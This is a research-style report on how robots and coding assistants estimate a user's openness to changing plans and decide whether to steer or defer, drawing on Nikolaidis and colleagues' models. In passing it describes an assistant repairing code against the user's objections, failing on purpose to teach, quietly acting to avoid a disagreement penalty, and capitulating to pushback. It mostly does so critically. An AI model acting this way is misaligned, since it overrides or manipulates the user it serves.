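# Steering or Deferring: Planning Under Uncertainty About a User's Willingness to Change Course

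## The choice between steering and deferring

A robot or software assistant often has reason to expect that its user's chosen plan is worse than an available alternative. It can try to move the user to the alternative or help with the chosen plan. Which works out better depends heavily on whether the user would reconsider, which the assistant cannot observe. Researchers in human-robot collaboration have treated this willingness as a hidden quantity that the robot estimates during the task. Much of this approach also applies to language-model assistants, though imperfectly.

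*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes the standard case, in which a person and a mobile robot with arms have to carry a table out of a room. They must first turn the table to get it through the door. One way of turning it leaves the robot facing the door, with a clear view of the way out for its forward-facing sensor, while the other leaves it facing away, so the sensor is no help. The person has little experience with the robot, knows nothing about the sensor, and prefers the second way. When the two push in opposite directions, the table does not move. The robot has not worked with this person before and has no information about how they will react to resistance.

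The designers could give the robot a fixed rule. If it always insists on turning the table the better way, the table will probably get out, since the person cannot finish the job alone and has to give in. But the robot overrides the person for no reason they can see, and Nikolaidis and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this erodes trust, makes the team perform worse over time and may lead people to stop using the robot. If the robot always follows the person instead, it avoids the conflict but makes no use of its sensor. It also locks in the worse plan, because the person sees the table get through the door and has no hint that the other way was better.

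Always following the person makes sense when their preference defines a good result. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) call this the leader-assistant arrangement in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, and argue that it is no longer the best arrangement once the robot has information the person lacks.

Both rules ignore the person's willingness to switch. In the table study, the researchers instead tested a single policy that takes it into account. They ran it with three simulated people who differed in adaptability (roughly, the chance at each step that the person switches to the robot's plan). The robot starts by turning the table toward the better plan. If the person never switches, the robot adopts the person's plan after two steps. A person who always switches does so after one step of disagreement. When the person has a 0.75 chance of switching,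 the robot needs several steps to estimate their adaptability, and they also end up on the better plan.

### Repair or rewrite

A second case involves software rather than furniture. A user has a program that works but is untidy, and asks a coding assistant to rewrite it from scratch. The assistant expects that repairing the program would serve the user better. Suppose the repair is worth 11 and the rewrite 10, and the assistant loses 0.32, the disagreement cost, for each round in which it opposes the user's plan.

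The numbers come from a robotics experiment in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), where people used a joystick to direct a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The units are arbitrary and only the proportions matter. Repair is better by 1, so three rounds of argument, which lose 0.96 in total, use up nearly all of the possible gain. After a fourth round the loss reaches 1.28, which is more than the assistant gains even if the user finally agrees to the repair. If repair were better by 5, the assistant could argue for fifteen rounds and still come out ahead.

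The table model has no such penalty because it doesn't need one. When the person and robot disagree about the table, nothing moves, so a robot rewarded only for getting the table out of the room must eventually give way to a stubborn partner. The joystick, by contrast, only sends a request, and the robot's own actions move the arm. A planner that counted only the outcome would therefore go to the better bottle every time and ignore the joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues added the penalty so that the planner would take the user's opposition into account. A coding assistant is in the same position as the arm. With write access to the files, it could repair the program while the user was still typing objections, and it would score well for doing so if only the outcome counted.

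The case is plausible. *XYEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle bad advice, includes a simulated user who confidently proposes an action as the solution. This user drops the idea only after the agent fully explains why it will not help, and if the agent agrees to it, the user confirms it whatever the consequences. Some real users ask in advance to be challenged. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) examined the written rules that developers give their coding agents and found that some developers instruct the agent to challenge a suboptimal request, propose something better and explain the trade-offs.

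### The planning tools

In models of such cases, a *state* describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For the program, that means the condition of the code, the plan the user currently favours, and how open the user is to changing it. An *action* is something the assistant can do in a round, such as arguing for the repair or starting on the rewrite. A *reward* is the model's numerical value for the result, which here is 11, 10, or a loss of 0.32.

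*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, a repair that arrives one round late is worth 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, and one that arrives two rounds late is worth about 9.93, which is less than an immediate rewrite. The table model penalizes delay in this way. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, also interpret this factor as a 5% chance at every step that the interaction ends. In the program case, the 0.32 already penalizes each round of opposition, so discounting isn't needed.

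The user's openness is a *hidden state*, which means that it affects what happens but the assistant cannot observe it directly. The assistant can instead hold a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possibilities. Suppose half of the users who make this request will never give up the rewrite, and the other half will agree to a repair with probability 0.5 each time the assistant argues for it. The assistant then starts with a belief of 0.5 that this user is open. A single best guess would be a poor substitute for this belief, because an assistant that is 51% sure that a user is open should often act differently from one that is 99% sure.

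*Bayes' rule* is the recipe for revising a belief. Weight each possibility by how strongly it predicted what just happened, then rescale the weights so that they sum to one. If the assistant argues for the repair and the user refuses, the calculation is

$$P(\text{open} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

A second refusal lowers the belief to one fifth. The belief never reaches zero, because an open user can refuse any number of times by chance.

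A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) combines these pieces in a model of a sequence of choices where part of the state is hidden. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A solution to a POMDP is a policy that prescribes an action for every belief the assistant might hold. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the prize door correctly 85% of the time.

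With no information, opening a door is worth −45 on average. After one growl from the left, the agent should be 85% sure that the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door is still worth −6.5 on average. A second growl from the left raises the belief to about 97% and the average value of opening the right-hand door to about +6.7. When the agent can play indefinitely, the best policy is to keep listening until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other.

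Listening is worthwhile for its *value of information*, the expected improvement in later decisions from what an action reveals. A POMDP does not separate actions that get things done from actions that gather information, because most do both. Stopping to ask a question takes time, as Kaelbling and colleagues note, and a robot that moves forward into a wall learns where the wall is. Likewise, arguing for the repair may persuade the user, and if it fails, the refusal is evidence about the user. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) similarly argues that a proposal the user will probably reject can still be worth making for what the rejection reveals, and that an assistant that only maximises immediate acceptance will miss this. The tiger analogy fails in one respect, because listening does not move the tiger, whereas an argument may change the user.

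Solving POMDPs exactly is intractable in general, and the difficulty grows quickly with the number of states the belief must cover. A *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, or MOMDP, reduces this difficulty by separating the visible part of the state from the hidden part and keeping a belief about only the hidden part. *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, by Ong, Png and colleagues, gives the example of an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations. Together these make 12,500 states, and a belief over all of them needs a probability for each. If the vehicle's instruments measure depth and orientation accurately, 100 probabilities are enough. The method suits the steering problem well because most of the relevant state is visible. The table model has 734 visible states and five possible levels of adaptability,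 which make 3,670 combinations, but the robot's belief consists of only five numbers.

### Steering, deferring and capitulating

An assistant *steers* when it acts or speaks to move the user from their current plan to another. It *defers* when it helps carry out the user's plan even though it expects another to be better. An assistant that tells the user once that it would have repaired the program, and then writes a good new one, has deferred without changing its opinion.

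To *capitulate* is to drop or reverse a stated judgement because the user objected, when the objection gave no new reason. Suppose the assistant calls the rewrite a mistake, the user replies "I don't think so", and the assistant then calls it an excellent idea. The code may be the same as if the assistant had deferred, but the user has lost the warning and may now take the assistant's praise as independent support for the plan.

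It can be hard to tell from outside which of these has happened. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) records how sixty language models respond when a user pushes. It sorts responses by whether the model held or folded and by what else it did, with labels such as "held and provided an alternative" and "folded and warned". A model that folds and warns may well be deferring, since the warning suggests that its judgement has not changed. A model that changes its answer because it has found its own mistake has reconsidered rather than capitulated. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small open models on multiple-choice questions without giving any reason. One of them, Qwen3-4B, gained nothing from the challenge when its reply was limited to 96 tokens (word fragments). With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The objection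 carried no information about the answer in either condition, but with more room it could prompt a useful second look. The same models also abandoned right answers under the same kind of challenge, so the content of the objection alone does not distinguish reconsideration from capitulation.

The assistant also has options between steering and deferring. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act on their own initiative, lists several: offering a suggestion without carrying it out, asking a clarifying question, continuing to observe, choosing a reversible alternative, and staying silent. In the program case, the assistant could ask what is wrong with the current code. The question doesn't oppose the user's plan, so the 0.32 arguably doesn't apply, and the answer may reveal both the user's reasons and their openness to changing course. The assistant could also wait until the user has seen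 how large the rewrite would be, though by then the work may be too far along to abandon. Or it could repair one module in a separate copy that the user can discard, which would give the user something to judge besides the assistant's word.

### What the simple picture leaves open

All of this assumes that the assistant has ranked the plans correctly. In the bottle experiment the ranking was correct by construction, because the experimenters waited until participants had chosen a bottle and then designated the other one as the better goal. For a coding assistant, the 11 and the 10 are its own estimates, and the user may know something that reverses them, such as that a library the program depends on loses support next month. The assistant may therefore be wrong, and a user's refusal may be evidence about the plan as well as about the user.

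The calculation also doesn't account for which means are acceptable. It gives 11 whether the user switches because the assistant laid out the drawbacks honestly or because it exaggerated them. In their summary of this line of work, Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a robot that may fail on purpose to teach its human partner. That might be harmless with bottles on a table, but doing it with someone's code would need a justification that the reward function can't provide.

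Concern about trust motivates the whole approach, but the table model's reward has no term for trust, and the arm model represents it with a penalty that is the same in the tenth round of disagreement as in the first. Real users presumably remember how earlier disagreements turned out, so an assistant that was right last week can press harder today.

The last issue is *what happens when preferences change*. The arm model lets the user change goals but holds their adaptability fixed for the length of the task. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) drops that assumption and lets a person's stubbornness change while they and the robot carry something together. The robot has little influence if stubbornness sets in quickly, but if it sets in slowly, the robot can persuade its partner to take its chosen path before it does. This is an uncomfortable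 argument for steering early, since it rewards the assistant for influencing users before they have settled on a view. A user whom the assistant has talked into repairs a dozen times may also come to prefer repairs, and the figures of 11 and 10 don't show whether to score the result by the old preference or the new one.

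## What openness to changing course is

The table-carrying model represents the partner's openness as a number called *adaptability*, α. This number comes from the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model (BAM), which Nikolaidis and colleagues built to predict how a person reacts when a robot follows a different plan from theirs. Adaptability is narrower than openness in the everyday sense, and the same researchers' experiments suggest that it partly reflects what the person has learned about the robot.

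### The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model

BAM describes each way of doing the task as a *mode*, a fixed rule that assigns an action to both partners in every situation. In the table task, one mode is turning the table clockwise and the other is turning it counter-clockwise. At each step the person follows a mode $\mu_H$ and sees the robot following a mode $\mu_R$. If the two differ, the person's mode at the next step is

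$$\mu_H' = \begin{cases} \mu_R & \text{with probability } \alpha \\ \mu_H & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha. \end{cases}$$

In the table study, the simulated person who never switched had α = 0 and the one who always switched had α = 1. If the robot keeps to its plan, a person with α = 0.25 takes four steps on average to switch and has a 42% chance (0.75³) of not having switched after three. The model also allows a small probability, ε, that the person does something that fits neither mode. If that happens, the robot leaves its estimate of α unchanged.

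*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) restates the model and specifies that a person can switch only when they and the robot disagree, meaning that the two are following different modes. A user who accepts a repair they already wanted therefore provides no evidence about α.

The "bounded memory" in BAM is the person's: the model assumes that people look back over only the last *k* steps and take the robot's plan to be whichever one it followed most often in that time. Nikolaidis and colleagues borrow this from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions, and from game-theory models of players with limited recall. Keeping *k* small is also practical, because the number of states grows exponentially with *k*.

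However, too short a memory can leave the person and the robot swapping plans back and forth, which happened in 23% of the samples in a pilot with 30 people and *k* = 1. When the person returned to their original plan, the robot had followed that same plan one step earlier, so it took the return as a sign of adaptability. Some participants were very unhappy with this. With *k* = 3, the robot recognises that the person has gone back to their own plan and lowers its estimate of their adaptability, and the main experiments used this value.

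### What the definition assumes

BAM gives each person one α for the whole task, regardless of how much better the other plan is or how much the person would have to give up. In the program case, a user with α = 0.5 would be as likely to abandon a rewrite after a month's work as one they thought of a minute ago.

Because the number stays fixed, a tenth argument for the repair has the same chance of persuading the user in the model as the first, even after nine have failed. The model also leaves out everything before the last *k* steps, so it can't represent a user who remembers that the assistant broke a module in March. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this kind, and expect much more complex behaviour where people reflect on a long history or on each other's beliefs, as in poker. In this respect, a conversation about someone's code is probably closer to poker than to turning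 a table.

BAM's least realistic assumption may be that a person's reason for switching makes no difference. Someone who gives in because the table won't otherwise move is treated the same as someone who has decided the robot is right. In their summary of this work, Nikolaidis and colleagues also describe a model in which a person's valuation of the plans can change to match the robot's as they watch what happens. Someone who had changed in this way would keep to the better plan after the robot stopped pushing for it, whereas a person with α = 1 in BAM would follow the robot back to the worse plan just as readily.

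Other researchers have used α more loosely. *Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019) defines it as the probability that the user will comply with the robot's decision, and its robot initially assumes that α = 1. The table robot instead starts by treating five values of α from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This report uses "compliance" only for the response to a spoken request, which needs a separate number.

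### Four users who refuse

Suppose that four users ask for the rewrite, the assistant argues once for the repair, and all four refuse.

Ana refuses because the assistant broke her build last week and she doesn't believe its estimate. She would accept the same advice from a colleague. She lacks *trust*, the expectation that the assistant will perform well.

Ben believes the assistant's account of the code, but he has rewritten a dozen programs like this one and is sure he can do it again in a day. He refuses because of his *self-confidence*, his belief in his own ability.

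Carla accepts that a repair would be quicker and safer than a rewrite. But she will have to maintain the program for years, hates the old code, and would happily pay more to be rid of it. This is a *strong preference*, and evidence about the cost of the rewrite won't change her mind because she has already taken it into account.

Dmitri is *uncertain about his own preference*. He asked for a rewrite because it was the first thing that came to mind, and he rejects the alternative because he hasn't thought about it. He might change his plan within a minute if asked what he needs from the program.

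Because the four refusals look alike, an assistant that used BAM and started with the same belief about each person would lower its estimate of α by the same amount each time. But it should respond to them differently. Dmitri is quite willing to revise the plan, and Carla is not. Ana is willing to revise it, but not on this assistant's word, so a repaired module that passes her own tests might persuade her where another argument would fail. Ben may reconsider once he sees how large the program is.

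*Politeness* causes the opposite mistake. A fifth user says the repair is a good idea, then asks for the first module of the rewrite. An assistant that counted the polite reply as a switch would overestimate the user's openness. This can't happen in the table task, where the person shows their choice by pushing, but in a conversation a user can agree with a plan and not act on it. The user might even let the repair go ahead to avoid an argument. BAM would then record a switch, although the user still wants the rewrite and may ask for it again next week.

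### Whether openness is a stable trait

If α were a stable trait of the person, an assistant could measure it once and use the result in later tasks. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this in two experiments with people recruited online.

In the first study, 43 people turned a simulated table by clicking buttons. All of them initially preferred the worse way of turning it. They did the task twice, then twice more after the researchers reset the robot's belief about each person, so it tried again to lead everyone to the better plan. At the start and after each trial, participants rated on a five-point scale how trustworthy the robot was and how confident they were in their own ability to complete the task.

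In the first part, people who had rated their trust in the robot higher at the start were more likely to switch, and people who had rated their self-confidence higher were less likely to. If the fitted coefficients are read per point on the scale, an extra point of trust multiplied the odds of switching by about 4.6, and an extra point of self-confidence divided them by about five. The two ratings together classified 74% of people correctly, compared with 53% for guessing that everyone would hold out. So trust and self-confidence both help to determine α, though they are distinct from it, as the cases of Ana and Ben suggest.

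The researchers expected that people who held out would trust the robot more after it gave way to them, and that this trust would make them more willing to switch in the second part. Their trust rose, but only three of the 23 (13%) switched. Everyone who had switched in the first part stayed with the better plan, so the overall share following it rose from 47% to 53%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

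Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that those who held out had also become more self-confident. They had finished the task their own way and had good reason to think the same moves would work again. The trust rating is also ambiguous, because giving way shows that a robot is cooperative but gives little reason to think its plan was better. The experiment had no comparison group whose robot refused to give way, so it can't show how much of the persistence came from the robot's yielding and how much from people who would have held out anyway.

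In the second experiment, 58 people did two rounds with the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. The researchers asked each person which side they preferred and then gave the robot a conflicting goal, so that the two would block each other until one moved over. Of the people who had held out with the table, 79% held out again in the hallway, while only 50% of those who had switched with the table switched again. Behaviour in the first task explained about 12% of the variance in the second, which the researchers describe as a weak effect.

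The participants' explanations suggest why the pattern is lopsided. Those who held out with the table had watched the robot give in, and many expected it to do so again. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Those who had switched never saw what the robot would do if they refused, so they had learned much less about it. Some reasons were unrelated to the robot's past behaviour. Among people who switched with the table and then held out in the hallway, 29% said they were on the correct side, because people should walk on the right.

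An earlier group of 65 people, who did only the hallway task, provides some further support for this explanation. In that group, 48% switched. People who had switched with the table switched in the hallway at almost the same rate, but only 21% of those who had held out did. If α were simply a fixed trait, the table task should have separated more adaptable people from less adaptable ones, so those who switched with the table should have switched in the hallway more often than the earlier group, and those who held out less often. Only those who held out differed much from the earlier group, as expected if only they had learned something. However, the researchers recruited the two samples separately, and with about sixty people in each, chance could account for some of the gap.

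A user's history of refusals may therefore be partly a history of the assistant giving in. The cause hardly matters for predicting the next refusal, but it matters a great deal for deciding what to do, because an assistant that planned across many tasks would have to count teaching the user to insist as a drawback of deferring. The table robot plans for one task at a time, so it ignores this effect. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people become less adaptable as they come to believe the robot is more adaptable, but they leave that hypothesis for future work.

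### The weight people give to advice

Psychologists who study advice have measured something close to openness in a simpler setting. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to estimate the dates of 15 historical events. He then showed them another student's estimate for each event and let them revise their own. If *i* is the initial estimate, *a* the advice and *f* the final estimate, then

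$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{f-i}{a-i}.$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, sees someone else's estimate of 1830, and settles on 1885. The student has moved 20 of the 75 years between the two estimates, which is a weight of about 0.27.

That was also the average in the study. The advisers were about as accurate as the people they advised, so equal weighting would have been a sensible starting point, and Yaniv calculated that the best weights would have averaged 0.44. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already found that people discount advice in this way and quickly form an opinion of an adviser. They also found that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain, which is consistent with Ana's refusal after one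 broken build.

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. This fits his finding that students who knew more history gave advice less weight (0.20, against 0.33 for those who knew less), since they presumably had more reasons of their own. Ben's confidence may work similarly.

In a second study, the more knowledgeable students gave less weight to advice far from their own estimate (0.17) than to advice close to it (0.33), while the less knowledgeable students showed no clear decline. BAM has no equivalent of this effect, because α is the same for small and large changes of plan. On Yaniv's evidence, an expert user might accept a proposal to repair one module but reject a proposal to repair everything, even if their general openness stayed the same.

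The students had no stake in which date was right, and Yaniv paid them for accuracy, so weight of advice measures how far people revise a belief without the influence of a preference like Carla's. It also records partial movement, which α cannot. Suppose a user thinks the rewrite is worth 3 more than the repair, while the assistant thinks the repair is worth 1 more than the rewrite, so they are 4 apart. If the user gives the assistant's view a weight of 0.27, they move by 1.08 and still favour the rewrite by 1.92. They refuse, and BAM treats the refusal as evidence of low adaptability, although the argument has removed about a third of their reason for refusing. If each new argument closed the same fraction of the remaining gap, the user would refuse four times and agree the fifth time. New evidence each time might have this effect, but repeating the same opinion probably wouldn't.

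Evidence about who takes advice gives only limited support to the idea of a general trait. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Information suggesting how good the advice was was the only unique predictor of the overall weight people gave it, and there was no evidence that age, gender or individualism made a difference. By contrast, *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* reports that Chinese participants were more receptive to advice than German ones, though they still made too little use of it. These results suggest that an assistant would learn more from how a user regards its advice than from the user's age or gender, but they don't rule out lasting differences between individuals. In Yaniv's first study, the middle half of the students had average weights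 ranging from 0.19 to 0.47, a wide spread for people answering the same questions.

### Readiness to change

Research on counselling treats openness as a stage in a person's own thinking, which they may have reached before anyone advises them. Prochaska and DiClemente (1983), in *Stages and Processes of Self-Change of Smoking*, sorted 872 volunteers into five stages. People in *precontemplation* smoked and did not intend to quit within a year. People in *contemplation* were seriously thinking about quitting. People in *action* had quit within the past six months, and people in *maintenance* had stayed off cigarettes for at least six months. The fifth group had tried to quit within the past year and *relapsed*.

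The volunteers also reported how often they had used each of ten methods of change in the past month, such as looking for information about smoking or removing reminders of it. People in precontemplation used eight of the ten less than any other group. People in contemplation scored highest on seeking information. If the same holds for plans, a comparison of costs will be more useful to a user who already doubts the rewrite than to one who has never considered an alternative. The analogy is loose, because smoking is a habit of many years and a user may decide what to do with a program in ten minutes.

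The study compared different people at one moment, so it couldn't show anyone moving from stage to stage. Prochaska and DiClemente also say they can't tell from their data what leads people to start considering change. A later study, *The Process of Smoking Cessation* by DiClemente, Prochaska and colleagues, followed 1,466 smokers who were in precontemplation, contemplation or a further stage called preparation. Their stage at the start predicted whether they tried to quit and whether they had succeeded one month and six months later.

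This is good evidence that readiness predicts behaviour, but weaker evidence that it comes in stages, because a continuous quantity cut into three bands would also predict quitting. Some of the cuts look arbitrary. For example, a smoker is in contemplation if they plan to quit in eleven months, but not if they plan to quit in thirteen. Simply Psychology's *Transtheoretical Model*, a teaching page on the theory behind these studies, criticises the boundaries as blurry, particularly the one between contemplation and preparation, and says the theory neglects social influences such as living conditions and unemployment. Prochaska and DiClemente's relapse group also fits the scheme awkwardly, since its answers resembled a mixture of contemplation and action.

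The table model also divides adaptability, a continuous quantity, into five levels. Nikolaidis and colleagues chose five after checking that this was enough to capture the behaviour they saw in the task. The robot can split its belief between neighbouring levels, so a person who falls between two levels causes little difficulty. Prochaska and DiClemente proposed grouping clients by stage for treatment, which gives a counsellor no such way to handle a borderline case.

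## Inferring openness from disagreement and behaviour

Unlike a counsellor, the table robot can't ask its partner how ready they are to change. It has to estimate the partner's adaptability, α, from whether they give way when the two disagree.

### The belief update by hand

The robot starts with a probability of 0.2 on each of its five values of α. A person refuses to switch with probability 1 − α, so after a refusal the robot applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the five probabilities by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The products sum to 0.5, so it divides each by 0.5 to get its updated belief.

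| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| One refusal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two refusals | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Three refusals | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 |
| A switch at the first request | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The mean is also the robot's probability that the person will switch at the next attempt. It starts at one in two and falls to one in six after two refusals. Each refusal lowers the mean by less than the one before, because the robot already considered a refusal more likely.

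The robot that Nikolaidis and colleagues built leaves its belief unchanged when it and the person first push in opposite directions, because the person has not yet seen the robot's plan and can't have rejected it. The robot counts a refusal only when the person pushes the same way again. Similarly, a user who asks for a rewrite has not turned down a repair that nobody has mentioned.

With so few observations, the starting belief has a large effect. In the hallway experiment with 65 people, the robot's final estimates averaged 0.85 for those who switched and 0.07 for those who didn't. This might suggest that most people are either very adaptable or hardly adaptable at all, although anyone who holds out for a whole task will end with a low estimate. A robot built on that assumption could start with probabilities of 0.4 on each extreme, 0.1 on the middle value and 0.05 on each of the other two.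 Its mean estimate would still be 0.5, but a single refusal would lower it to 0.09 rather than 0.25.

In this model, a robot that always defers learns nothing about the person's openness. When the robot follows the person's plan, the person has no other plan to switch to, so they carry on as before whether α is 0 or 1. Their next push is equally likely under every value of α, so each value keeps its probability of 0.2, however many tasks they complete this way.

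The bottle experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues shows that smooth cooperation can hide a person's willingness to change course. Of 17 participants who worked with a robot arm that always helped them towards the bottle they wanted, 15 went to that bottle in all three trials. But when the arm pressed for the other bottle and gave way only to people it judged stubborn, 12 of 16 participants switched in at least one trial. Only one person who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot.

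Since only disagreement is informative here, a planner may even benefit from opposing someone who is right. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that in a task with several stages, the robot might disagree at a stage where a clash does little harm, even if the person is already following the best plan for that stage. What it learns could help later, when a clash would do more harm. A coding assistant has a gentler option: it can ask how settled the user's plan is, but the model has no way to represent the answer.

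### Inferring the goal at the same time

With the table, a single push shows which plan the person is following. Joystick input is less clear, because pushing forward brings the arm closer to both bottles, and people sometimes overshoot or push the wrong way. The robot arm therefore has to infer the user's goal as well as their adaptability. It keeps a probability for each combination of goal and adaptability, so two bottles and five values of α give ten probabilities.

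Nikolaidis and colleagues update these numbers with a *Bayes filter*, which applies Bayes' rule repeatedly to something that can change between observations. If *g* is the user's goal before the robot's latest move and *g′* is their goal afterwards, the new belief is

$$b'(\alpha, g') \propto P(\text{joystick input} \mid g') \sum_{g} P(g' \mid g, \alpha, \text{robot's move}) \; b(\alpha, g).$$

The sum predicts how the user's goal may have changed in response to the robot. The term in front of it then gives more weight to goals that better explain the user's joystick input.

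The user is also uncertain about the robot, since an arm moving straight ahead could be heading for either bottle. A user who hasn't noticed that the robot is heading right can't be refusing to follow it. The robot therefore estimates the user's belief about its goal from how probable its recent moves would be if it were heading for each bottle. If a user who wants the left bottle assigns probability *q* to the robot heading right, they switch with probability α*q* rather than α.

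In an example with invented figures, the robot knows that the user started out wanting the left bottle, and that people push towards their current goal 80% of the time and the opposite way 20% of the time. If the robot moves plainly to the right (*q* = 1) and the user pushes left, the mean of α falls from 0.5 to 0.35. An unmistakable refusal would lower it to 0.25, but here there is a 20% chance that the user has switched and pushed the wrong way. If the robot's move is ambiguous (*q* = 0.5), the same push lowers the mean only to 0.44.

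Agreement is also weaker evidence of openness when the user's original preference is unknown. If the robot has clearly moved right and the user then pushes right, the mean rises to 0.65. It rises only to 0.56 if the robot started with no information about which bottle the user wanted, because the user may have wanted the right bottle all along. In the program case, a user who replies "fine, repair it" may have changed their mind or may never have cared much about the rewrite.

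The robot's estimate of what the user believes also affects the reward. The planner penalizes disagreement in proportion to how likely the user is to think the robot is opposing them, so a robot with unclear intentions receives a smaller penalty. It is also less likely to persuade the user, which limits the advantage. Still, this would be a bad incentive for an assistant with write access to someone's code, because quietly starting the repair would hardly count as disagreement.

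Slow inference can also favour the robot's plan. In simulations with users who never switched, the arm still sometimes reached the better bottle. These users sometimes pushed forward at first, which gave the robot little information about their goal. By the time it had identified them as stubborn, it was close enough to the better bottle to keep going. Similarly, a coding assistant might finish a repair because it was nearly done by the time it realised that the user really wanted a rewrite, and the reward function would record this as a success.

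### When a return looks like a concession

Even when each push is clear, the robot can misinterpret a sequence of pushes. This happened in 23% of cases in a pilot study by Nikolaidis and colleagues that used a one-step memory.

Suppose the person wants to turn the table counter-clockwise and the robot wants to turn it clockwise. The person refuses once to switch, and the mean of α falls to 0.25. The robot then switches to counter-clockwise, but at the same moment the person switches to clockwise, so they still block each other. Because the person has switched, the mean rises back to 0.5.

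The person now turns counter-clockwise again. With a one-step memory, the robot compares this only with the step before, when the robot was turning counter-clockwise and the person clockwise. The person seems to have adopted the robot's plan, so the mean rises to 0.58 and the robot goes back to insisting on clockwise. With a three-step memory, the robot takes each side's plan to be the one it has followed most often, which is counter-clockwise for the person and clockwise for itself. It therefore treats the same push as a refusal, so the mean falls to 0.43 and the robot gives way.

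Nikolaidis and colleagues don't report how often the robot still misread people when it used the longer memory, so there is no figure to compare the 23% with. A three-step memory isn't always best. One step was enough for the robot arm, since most people who changed their goal were reacting to the arm's previous move. A longer memory also makes a robot slower to notice a real change of mind.

The example also shows a weakness that a longer memory doesn't fix. A refusal rules out α = 1 and a switch rules out α = 0, so after one of each, the estimate can never fall below 0.25, however often the person refuses afterwards. This holds even if the switch was an accident. The joystick model is less sensitive to such accidents because it allows for mistaken inputs.

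### The identification problem

A user who turns down a repair may have a closed mind on the subject. They may also know something the assistant doesn't, in which case the assistant's ranking of the plans could be wrong. They may think "repair" means patching the one bug they mentioned. Or they may be bargaining, and would accept a repair but expect the assistant to give in first, as many people in the hallway expected of the robot.

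Suppose the assistant gives each of these four explanations a probability of 0.25, and that under each one the user would refuse 90% of the time. After a refusal, Bayes' rule multiplies all four probabilities by 0.9, and rescaling returns them to 0.25, where they would stay after ten more refusals. This is an *identification problem* because the explanations predict the same observations, so more observations of the same kind can't distinguish them. The joystick model at least allows for one explanation besides low adaptability, which is that the user hasn't recognised where the robot is going.

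The assistant needs an observation that is more likely under some explanations than others. It could ask the user what is wrong with a repair. Suppose a user with a better reason would give a specific, checkable answer 80% of the time, a user with a closed mind 20% of the time, and a user who fits either of the other two explanations 30% of the time. If the user gives such an answer, the probability of a better reason doubles to 0.5 and the probability of a closed mind halves to 0.125.

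Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because people can find reasons for a decision they have already made. The user's reaction when the assistant answers a reason is better evidence. For example, a user might object that a repair would break the program's interface, and the assistant might show that it wouldn't. If the user was relying on that objection, they should become more willing to accept the repair. If they immediately raise a different objection, and then another, they probably have some other reason for refusing.

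The user's questions also help the assistant judge openness. "How long would a repair take?" suggests that the user is still considering one. "So you'd leave the old database in place?" may reveal a misunderstanding, which the assistant can correct before drawing any conclusions from the refusal.

Bargaining is harder to detect, since a determined bargainer behaves like someone with a closed mind. An offer to trade, such as accepting a repair of one module in return for a rewrite of another, would be a sign of bargaining. Pressing until the user gives in wouldn't distinguish the two. In one version of the table experiment, the robot never yielded, and every participant eventually switched because there was no other way to finish. Their switching didn't show how open any of them had been.

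Agreement can mislead in similar ways. One person in the hallway experiment switched because it seemed easier, and some of those who switched in the table experiment thought the robot couldn't move backwards. Neither reason implies that they thought the robot's plan was better. In conversation, a user may also agree out of politeness.

A user's later behaviour is better evidence of openness than their initial agreement. If a user who wanted their code rewritten agrees to a repair because they are convinced, they will probably build on the repaired code, but if they agree out of politeness, they may ask for the rewrite again as soon as the assistant stops recommending the repair. This test works only if the assistant does stop. Even then, the user may ask again because they have learned something new or because their openness has changed.

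### Whether language models ask

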